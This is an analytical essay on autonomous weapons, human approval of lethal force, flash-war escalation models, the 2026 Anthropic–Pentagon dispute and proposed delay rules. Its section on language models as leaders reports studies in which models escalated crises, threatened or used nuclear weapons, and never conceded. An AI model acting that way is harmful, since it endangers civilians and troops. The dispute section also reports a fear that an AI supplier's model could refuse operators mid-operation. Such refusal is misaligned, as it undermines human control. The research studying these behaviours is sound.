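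The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, argues that friction in military procedures used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes much of this friction. Losing the pause does harm only if people used it well, and the staff who trusted Maven to flag stale intelligence might not have used it well.

### Whether people are the slowest step

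Advocates of faster machines often cite battles that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, simulated with the US Army around 2020. DARPA's *SESU* program explored how a unit of 200 to 300 soldiers could disrupt a far larger enemy, and in the simulations, such a unit had swarms of drones and ground robots.

An expert on the program told an Army conference that the soldiers "constantly want to interrupt" their robots, according to Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*. Sending someone a picture of the target and waiting for them to look at it and press a button took "an eternity at machine speed". Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reported that the delay made these units lose to units with less human involvement. Breaking Defense, which covered the conference, quotes only a prediction: "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're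 going to lose." The public accounts don't appear to include the number of battles, the length of the delays or how often the robots shot at the wrong target.

The robots in these simulations could recognize threats and targets by themselves because the simulated world was "radically simplified". The expert accepted that AI could not yet do this in reality. When machines rarely misidentify anything, a person who checks their targets has few errors to catch and mostly slows them down. The simulations therefore measured the delay caused by human approval but left out most of its benefit.

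The expert also complained that soldiers who micromanage AI limit it to tactics people would think of. That is a good reason to let software choose routes and formations, but it has little to do with who approves a shot.

The US Air Force has produced better measurements in trials it has run in Las Vegas since 2025. The trials are called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), and a larger version is called MASH. Military crews and AI tools work on the same kinds of problem, such as how to strike a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons.

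| Trial | People without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48 percent of plans usable | Under 1 minute, 97 percent usable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI tools in DASH 2 were about 400 times as fast per plan as humans. But a general told reporters that not all of the tools' plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather, so a reviewer would need expertise to catch them. The general expected a person to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

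The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favorable. It rated the software's accuracy as on par with people's after two weeks of development, although one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output.

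DASH 3 is the strongest result for the machines, and it weakens the common assumption that they trade accuracy for speed. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that at least one tool made fewer errors than the people did. However, Henley's figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compare the best tool with typical human performance, and an average tool may have done much worse. The organizers also had to add the effects of weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it, and weather was the general's example of what the tools had got wrong in the previous trial.

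The MASH figures come from one captain, whose team had a week's practice between the two measurements. The Air Force was still analyzing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The newest DASH trial tested a mixed crew from the Air Force and Space Force, but Edwards's (2026) account, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, includes no times or error rates.

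In these trials, the software took over drafting plans, and people still made the final decision. The results show that an air force can save a great deal of time without removing people from that decision, but not how much more time removing them would save.

Whether speed forces people out of the decision depends on how long the rest of the strike takes. Suppose strike aircraft need 40 minutes to arm and 50 minutes to reach their target. With 19 minutes of human planning, the weapons land after 109 minutes. With one minute of machine planning and five minutes of human review, they land after 96. Review is now the slowest part of planning, which fits the argument that speed forces people out, but planning takes only six of the 96 minutes. Removing the reviewer would save five minutes, or about 5 percent.

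Slow logistics can cancel out all the time saved by a quick decision. In an Army wargame that Breaking Defense (2019) described, drones rushed ahead and found the enemy position, but the opposing players noticed them while they waited for the ground units to catch up. A faster decision to attack would only have made the wait longer. Intelligence can be even slower; the American database entry on Minab was years out of date.

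A person is the slowest step when everything else takes seconds, or when targets arrive faster than the available staff can review them. The Cipher Brief describes the second case as a problem in Ukraine.

### What rivals are doing

The claim that rivals will remove people from the decision is a forecast, and careful writers present it as one. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief says only that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling".

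The best evidence that speed forces people out of the decision comes from Russia, which has probably used drones that choose their own targets. Its later V2U drones carried no modem. But a drone without a radio link has no control signal to jam, which is reason enough to build one even if speed doesn't matter. The drones that flew to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia did not need to act faster than an opponent.

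Russia does want faster decisions elsewhere. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes Svod, a Russian command system that aims to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Analysts think Russia pursued such systems partly because its officers could not decide in time. Svod is meant to help lower-level units respond faster, and those units could still make the decision themselves, though an army that distrusts its officers' judgment has less to lose by automating it.

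Much less is publicly known about China. Its 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and its stated policy at the United Nations would forbid almost no weapons that an army would want. A US Army report quoted by Warrior Maven contrasts the Chinese approach with the American army's reliance on its soldiers' intuition and improvisation, but the US Army is a rival with its own plans to justify. The Communist Party insists on tight political control of its forces, which is a reason to expect caution about letting a machine fire first. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have had little chance to see how its commanders act under pressure.

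A Chinese planner could make an equally good case that the United States has already decided to remove people from the decision, though it hasn't, at least in public. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal year 2027, up from $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. The United States also declined to support a United Nations resolution, backed by 156 countries, that expressed concern about an arms race in such weapons. The planner could add Hegseth's memorandum and the April targeting doctrine as evidence. Americans who draw the same conclusion about China from similar signs could be wrong too.

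### When keeping people is costly and when it is ruinous

If a rival removes people from the decision to fire, whether a country should do the same depends on how much the advantage in speed is worth and how much the country suffers when its own machines fire at the wrong target.

In a simple model, two countries each choose whether to keep people in the decision to fire. A country that removes them loses 3 points because its machines make errors. If only one country removes them, it also gains points for being faster, and the other country loses the same number. If both remove them, neither is faster, and each still loses 3 points.

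First, let the advantage in speed be worth 1 point. Each box gives A's score, then B's:

| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 0, 0 | −1, −2 |
| **A removes people** | −2, −1 | −3, −3 |

A does better by keeping people in the decision whatever B does, since it gets 0 rather than −2 if B keeps people and −1 rather than −3 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both countries keep people without needing a treaty or trust. The slower side does lose something here, but it would lose more by copying the faster side.

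Now let the advantage be worth 10 points, because the slower side loses its fleet:

| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 0, 0 | −10, +7 |
| **A removes people** | +7, −10 | −3, −3 |

A and B now each do better by removing people from the decision, whatever the other does. Both end up with −3, when they could have had 0 by both keeping people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In this model, removing people becomes the better choice when the speed advantage is worth more than the 3 points lost to errors.

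Being slower may hurt more than being faster helps, since a navy can lose a ship in a minute and need years to replace it. If the faster side gains 2 points and the slower side loses 5, each country does best by doing whatever the other does. Both can keep people in the decision as long as each expects the other to. A false rumor that one side has stopped could then persuade the other to stop too, which is why the limited evidence about China matters.

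Countries that meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other for not cooperating. To do that, a country has to survive the first round and notice that the other has stopped cooperating. This may be hard to notice, since letting a weapon fire without human approval may take only a change of software.

Keeping people in the decision is sometimes ruinous, but the speed argument assumes it always is. The value of speed and the harm from errors differ between engagements at least as much as between countries, so a navy can make different choices for different weapons. Losing a few engagements because someone paused to look also doesn't have to mean losing a war.

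### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the argument became part of a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

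On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

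Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave speed as one reason for the Pentagon's position. In his example, reported by SecurityWeek, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to hit, while an automatic response would carry little risk because the target is in space and is "trying to get you".

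Another reason was dependence on a single supplier. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael told an interviewer of the fear that the software might go down or refuse a request during a fight and leave American troops at risk. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. Such a call would take far longer than a sailor pressing a button. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage rules.

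Anthropic's stated reason for the limit on weapons was reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. In a statement carried by Built In, the company said using current models this way would endanger both American troops and civilians. Neither side appears to have published tests of Claude choosing targets, so outsiders can't check the claim about reliability.

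The two sides may have agreed about missile defense, where speed matters most. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was open to automation there. Ships' guns have shot down missiles automatically for decades without a language model. As of April, the Congressional Research Service had found no public evidence that the Pentagon used any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

The main disagreement was over who sets the limits. The Pentagon argues that a government, unlike a software vendor, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Michael Horowitz points out in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American policy and law already require human responsibility for any use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. On this view, a company's extra rule is unnecessary as well as presumptuous.

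The case for Anthropic is that a contract allowing every lawful use permits a great deal. American policy doesn't require a person in the loop, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, so the contract would become more permissive whenever the policy did. The maker of a model may also know more than its customers about how it fails, which is a good reason to listen to the company's warning, or for the company to decline the work. But that doesn't settle whether a supplier should decide how its product is used once it is in service.

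Two courts have reached opposite results under different statutes, and neither decision depended on whether a person must approve a shot. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, but noted that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges considered it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and that this statute did not require a hostile motive.

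Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In October, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

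That same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two central to the court case.

Congress could set the limits itself. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) discusses a bipartisan House bill, introduced on July 17, that would keep any use of force by AI-enabled systems under human command responsibility.

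### Which engagements the argument covers

The speed argument is strongest for defense against missiles, rockets and shells that are seconds from impact. People have almost no time to decide, a slow response can mean losing a ship and its crew, and few harmless objects behave like the target. Even in these cases, people only have to give up approving each shot. They can still decide when to switch the system on and what it may fire at.

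Large drone raids can leave people enough time to decide or too little, depending on how close together the drones arrive. Interceptors in orbit are a harder case than Michael's example suggests, because they could misidentify a satellite launch as an attack.

The speed argument doesn't cover strikes on buildings, most attacks that staff plan hours ahead, or a drone that searches a front line all day. An army may have other reasons to let that drone choose its targets, such as jamming or a shortage of pilots, but it needs to defend those reasons separately.

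In the strait, the navy should keep a person in the decision even if its rival does not, although the operator has only 42 seconds. The navy risks losing one uncrewed boat if it waits and starting a war if it fires wrongly. As in the first table, speed helps little there and errors do great harm. The answer would be different for a boat guarding a crewed ship against an incoming missile.

A rival that learns the boats hold fire might start sinking them one after another. A navy with 200 boats can lose the first without being defenseless, and its government then has time to decide whether to give the other 199 new orders.

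## How a first shot between machines could escalate

That government has time to decide only if the other 199 boats don't start shooting by themselves. Their software may make them all fire back within seconds of an attack on one, and the rival's boats may run similar software. The result could be a flash war, a rapid exchange of force between automated systems that grows before people can stop it. None is known to have happened. The case for worrying about one rests on an analogy, some arithmetic and a small number of wargames.

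### The stock-market comparison

The analogy comes from Paul Scharre, whose *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, February 2016) compared autonomous weapons with the trading programs involved in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion. Scharre wrote of a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* now lists flash wars among the risks that writers on military AI commonly warn about.

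American regulators concluded that the 2010 flash crash began when one program sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and drove prices down quickly. Some researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre calls such manipulation "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting the predictable reactions of someone else's software.

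Much of this also applies to weapons. Rival navies, like rival traders, won't show each other their code, so nobody can test beforehand how their programs will interact.

Scharre also borrows the idea of tight coupling from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads straight to the next, with no slack for a person to step in. The second Patriot friendly-fire shoot-down of 2003 is an example. By Scharre's account, electromagnetic interference probably created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an operator responded by bringing the battery to "ready". But the battery was in automatic firing mode, so it launched a missile, which hit Nathan White's jet. The operator either didn't know or had forgotten that "ready" meant "fire".

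The comparison fails in one important way, because markets have authorities that can halt trading and cancel trades. During the crash, an automatic rule at a Chicago exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. The exchanges later canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a single stock when its price moves too fast, and these were triggered more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship afterward.

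Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash to escalate out of control. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, while a missile takes seconds or minutes to arrive and a boat carries only a few missiles.

### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

Suppose each attack provokes, on average, *g* attacks in return. If *g* is greater than 1, each round of the exchange is larger than the last. If it is less than 1, the rounds shrink and the shooting dies out.

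This example assumes that a single shot starts the exchange, that each round takes five seconds, and that each round is *g* times as large as the one before. At *g* = 1.6, the twelfth round comes after a minute and is about 280 times as large as the first shot (1.6¹² ≈ 281). At *g* = 0.8, the total never exceeds five shots, however long the exchange runs.

The value of *g* depends largely on the response rules people wrote for the boats. Suppose any boat may answer an attack on any other boat in its fleet. If eight boats are in range and each has a 20 percent chance of firing one shot in reply, *g* is 1.6. Now suppose only the boat under attack may shoot back, and only once. If one shot in five disables its target before it can reply, *g* is 0.8. The boats, missiles and reaction times could be identical in both cases.

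Speed has a different effect, which is to shorten the time in which people can intervene. This table gives the total number of shots in the first minute, including the one that started the exchange:

| *g* | Each round takes 5 seconds | Each round takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 48 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 749 | 5 |

If a supervisor needs a minute to stop the boats, they will have fired about five shots in the slow exchange at *g* = 1.6 and about 750 in the fast one. At *g* = 0.8, the delay hardly matters. Even the slow exchange at *g* = 1.6 needs someone to stop it, because it would otherwise reach 749 shots after six minutes.

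Five seconds is very quick for boats. The weapon in the strait takes 15 seconds to arrive, so the boats could keep up this pace only by responding to a launch without waiting for a hit. One navy can also slow the exchange without the other's agreement. If its boats wait a minute for a person's approval, every other round takes at least a minute, however fast the rival's boats are. The person may refuse to fire back, which lowers *g*.

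Ammunition and range limit how far the exchange can escalate. If each side has 20 boats within range, each carrying four missiles, there are 160 missiles in all. At *g* = 1.6 and five seconds a round, the boats would have fired most of them after 45 seconds, or somewhat fewer if some sank with missiles still aboard. Scharre similarly notes that a runaway autonomous weapon could attack its own side only until it ran out of ammunition. These limits could keep a flash war local, but a navy could still lose its whole force in the strait in under a minute.

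*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which these limits hardly matter. States leave the defense of their borders to millions of drones with hard-coded red lines. Each crossing sets off an overzealous counterattack, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side. Leaders who want to stop this look weak at home, and the war eventually kills almost everyone. The scenario is hypothetical and comes with no estimate of its likelihood. In the model's terms, it requires both a *g* above 1 and a nearly endless supply of weapons. Today's navies might reach a *g* above 1 by mistake, but they don't have that many weapons.

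One weakness of the model is that *g* can change partway through. An exchange between empty boats may be dying out when a stray missile hits a ship with 200 people aboard. People will then want to respond too, and they can draw on forces far outside the strait.

In 2003, a day after the British Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the exchange ended there. Scharre thinks that war's errors didn't multiply because operators could halt the Patriots, and that a version that nobody could stop could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

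### The fear of being hit first

Fear can cause the first shot, before any response rules apply. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Even if the burglar only wants to leave and the householder is happy to allow it, either may shoot out of fear that the other is about to, or that the other fears being shot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

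A simple calculation gives the point at which this fear makes shooting worthwhile. Suppose a commander loses 10 points if the other side hits first. Firing first at a side that really was about to attack costs 4, and firing needlessly costs 3. If *p* is the chance that the other side is about to attack:

> expected cost of waiting = 10*p*
>
> expected cost of firing = 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

Firing has the lower expected cost once *p* exceeds one third. If being hit first costs 16, the threshold falls to one fifth.

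Now suppose that both commanders put the chance of an attack at one quarter. If the loss from being hit first is 10, both hold fire. If it is 16, both do better to fire, and each can work out that the other has concluded the same. An attack that seemed to have a one-in-four chance is now close to certain, even though neither side has become more hostile and the only change is that their forces are easier to destroy in a first strike.

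Fast, coordinated weapons can have this effect if their first volley leaves the other side little to fire back with. They also allow less time to find out whether the fear is justified, and a machine that fires by itself must estimate *p* from its sensors. If one operator's mistake produced all five suspicious cues in the earlier aircraft example, a program that treated the cues as independent would estimate *p* at 71 percent instead of 3 percent. It would fire under either threshold, even though the correct estimate is below both.

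The threshold for firing first should be very high for a lone, uncrewed patrol boat in peacetime. Suppose that being hit first does 2 units of harm, firing first at a real attacker does 1, and firing needlessly does 30 because it may start a war. Firing first then reduces expected harm only if the chance of an attack is above about 97 percent.

In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter, a former US Navy officer, argues that the most serious danger becomes clear only when vessels are considered together. Panter expects most uncrewed vessels to work in networks with one another and with crewed ships. Many of the American craft closest to service are scouts and floating sensors, which an enemy would want to destroy first to blind the fleet. The loss of one could therefore look like the start of a war, in which a fleet that was hit first would lose its tactical picture, a far greater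 loss than a single boat.

The same fear could affect nuclear forces. A state that believes small underwater drones have found its ballistic missile submarines may think it has to use the submarines' missiles or lose them. Panter warns that a navy might deploy such drones widely because they carry no weapons or sailors and so seem harmless.

People sometimes decline to act on a warning that a machine would have to accept as true. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Petrov put the probability of a real attack close to zero because he had a general understanding of how a nuclear war would begin, which the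 warning system lacked. Scharre concedes that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack.

### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

The best-known simulation of a crisis between autonomous forces is a wargame that RAND, an American research organization, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies all had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo published a move-by-move summary.

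In a wargame, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. American and Japanese warships then held exercises with their missile defenses set to fully autonomous, while China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.

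China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies then decided they had put up with enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, but the American side said its next step might have been to attack China's carriers.

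RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. The summary also describes a slower process, in which the two sides disagreed about what it meant to destroy a machine. China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft were low-risk, but the other side responded to the accumulated losses by sinking a submarine and killing its crew. People made that decision, so this part of the game doesn't fit the definition of a flash war, even though machines had helped to cause the crisis.

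According to RAND, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when those roles are reversed. In the wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement, and China to the second. The safer arrangement put the allies at a disadvantage, because they spent much of the game reacting to China's moves.

To show resolve, players also changed how autonomous their systems were. Panter describes a similar tactic, in which a state sends vessels it can't recall to run a blockade and leaves the other side to decide whether to shoot. The threat works only if the opponent believes recall is impossible, and a state could lie about this while secretly keeping the ability to recall the vessels. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate.

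A single wargame can show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how likely that is. The players were also people imagining how machines would fight, so the game is weak evidence of how real software would behave in the first few seconds.

### Language models as leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. These studies concern the advice software might give a government after a first shot. A patrol boat that fires by a preset rule doesn't need a language model, and there would be no time for the 15 turns of decisions used in the simulations.

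The first studies used models that are now several generations old. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries and found that most of them escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases launched nuclear attacks. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

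Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention, and neither side knew the other's current choice.

Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. No model ever made concessions or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines also changed the results. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. Payne reports that a model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

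Payne's games included accidents like a mistaken shot by a patrol boat. Occasionally, the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the opponent saw an attack and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of Payne's simulations. In a small test of their own, the two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts gave AI players a border crisis between nuclear-armed states and let them set their own goals. But these players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

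This suggests that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu, and they acknowledge they don't know which difference mattered.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of games. It gave eight models 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

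These low rates are easier to reconcile with Payne's 95 percent than they appear, because a small chance of escalation at each step can become a large one over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. Deadlines, assigned goals and opponents who push back could account for much of the remaining gap.

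The models were also inconsistent. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. A staff that tested a model only once before a crisis would learn little about what the model would recommend during the crisis.

### Losing a machine and losing a crew

The best evidence that uncrewed forces might calm a crisis comes from human players. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died.

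All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one of them agreed. Seven games is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If three teams would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, the probability that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35.

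Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They did so even when the pilot was rescued, so the difference doesn't depend entirely on the pilot dying.

Real incidents fit the same pattern:

| Incident | Deaths aboard | Response |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea shoots down a US reconnaissance plane, 1969 | 31 | A large US military mobilization, but no attack |
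| Turkey shoots down a Russian drone, October 2015 | None | Russia publicly ignores it |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian jet, November 2015 | 1 | Russian airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria |
| Iran shoots down a US Navy drone, June 2019 | None | A US cyberattack |
| Russian jets bring down a US drone over the Black Sea, March 2023 | None | No US military retaliation |

The two Turkish cases are the most informative because they involved the same countries a month apart. Governments also seem more willing to shoot when nobody is aboard the target. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but that NATO only intercepted three Russian fighters that flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025.

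The table doesn't show that uncrewed aircraft prevent war, because the losses of crewed aircraft didn't lead to war either. Most such incidents end without war, so a handful of cases can't show how much using a drone lowers the risk. All three drones were also remotely piloted, and none was the attacker. Lin-Greenberg calls the effect of more autonomous drones an open question.

Panter doubts that lessons from the air apply at sea. Navies have not used uncrewed vessels enough to provide a record, and some vessels that look empty will have small crews for years to come. An attacker could attack one expecting the mild reaction that follows the loss of a machine, then learn that it had killed six sailors.

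### Which effect is stronger

Governments that find machine losses easier to tolerate may also risk machines more often. Economists call this moral hazard, as when someone takes more risks after buying insurance. Lin-Greenberg and Panter both expect it with drones, which leaders may send on missions they would consider too dangerous for a crew. Panter adds that a rival could mistake drones near its coast for preparations to attack. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation.

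Whether uncrewed patrols make war less likely therefore depends on how many incidents there are and how often an incident leads to war. In the earlier patrol example, the 200 uncrewed boats fired about twice as many wrongful first shots as a smaller crewed fleet. They would be safer only if each of those shots were less than about half as likely to start a war as one from a crewed boat.

A government could well tolerate a shot that sinks an empty boat, but not one that kills a fishing crew. It would make little difference to the victims' government that nobody was aboard the boat that fired. The navy that sent the boat might say that its software had failed. Panter asks when a rival would believe this, since the boat did what its code made it do. The two governments would need a way to talk, and Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the existing rules for avoiding incidents often fit uncrewed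 craft poorly.

The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games and in the real incidents all came from people who had time to consider what they had lost. The wargame teams had half an hour, and President Trump had most of a day in 2019. A boat that returns fire within five seconds has no such restraint unless someone has written it into the response rule. A navy can therefore rely on the lower stakes of losing a machine to limit escalation only if its boats wait for a person before they fire back.

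If a malfunctioning uncrewed boat sank another uncrewed boat in the strait and both fleets then waited for orders, the two governments would probably go no further than protests. If the other boats returned fire automatically, a missile might hit a crewed ship before the governments learned of the first shot.

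## Ways to keep the first shot under human control

If every boat had to wait for a person before firing, a single malfunction in the strait would be much less likely to become a battle. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to pass a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement.

### A five-second minimum

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik says the rule would cover lethal decisions about people and "platforms" (vehicles, ships and aircraft) when the engagement isn't urgent. It would exempt systems that shoot at incoming projectiles, such as Trophy on a tank or the guns that protect bases from rockets. A commander could waive the rule for a mission but would have to notify Congress. The group's longer paper compares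 this requirement with the notices Congress already gets about covert action and cyber operations.

Viteznik takes the lower end of the range, about three seconds, from the research on drivers. The upper end comes from studies of combat identification, in which soldiers did significantly worse when position reports arrived about ten seconds late. But late reports do harm because they are out of date, and someone who thinks for ten seconds while watching a live picture doesn't have that problem. These studies are therefore a weak reason to keep the minimum below ten seconds.

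Viteznik's own example shows that five extra seconds give an officer little time to check a target. An intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea sees a 94 percent confidence score for an attack boat closing on the fleet and approves the strike at once. The officer has no time to ask what explains the other 6 percent, whether the radio signal really comes from the vessel in the satellite image, or whether the software was trained on that kind of hull. With five more seconds, the officer could ask one of those questions, but could answer it only if the answer were already on the screen. Viteznik accepts that the rule is a minimum and that training and displays matter too.

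In the strait, the operator already has 42 seconds, so the five-second minimum adds nothing if the boat waits for approval. If the boat fires by a preset rule, the effect of the minimum depends on how the law is worded. The longer paper describes the minimum as turning fully autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones, which clearly implies that a person must approve the shot. But a law that only required five seconds to elapse would let the boat count down and fire without approval. If the picture took ten seconds to reach the shore, the boat would fire before its operator saw anything. Congress would have to start the clock when the picture appears on the operator's screen and require approval at the end.

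A five-second wait would usually do little harm in combat. Two boats closing at 80 knots get about 200 meters nearer in that time. Viteznik concedes that the wait would be a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian system that engages at machine speed, but argues that delays already exist, since Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. Viteznik puts those windows in the "low single-digit seconds", which is less than five, so the rule might slow existing defenses against aircraft or require a waiver for them.

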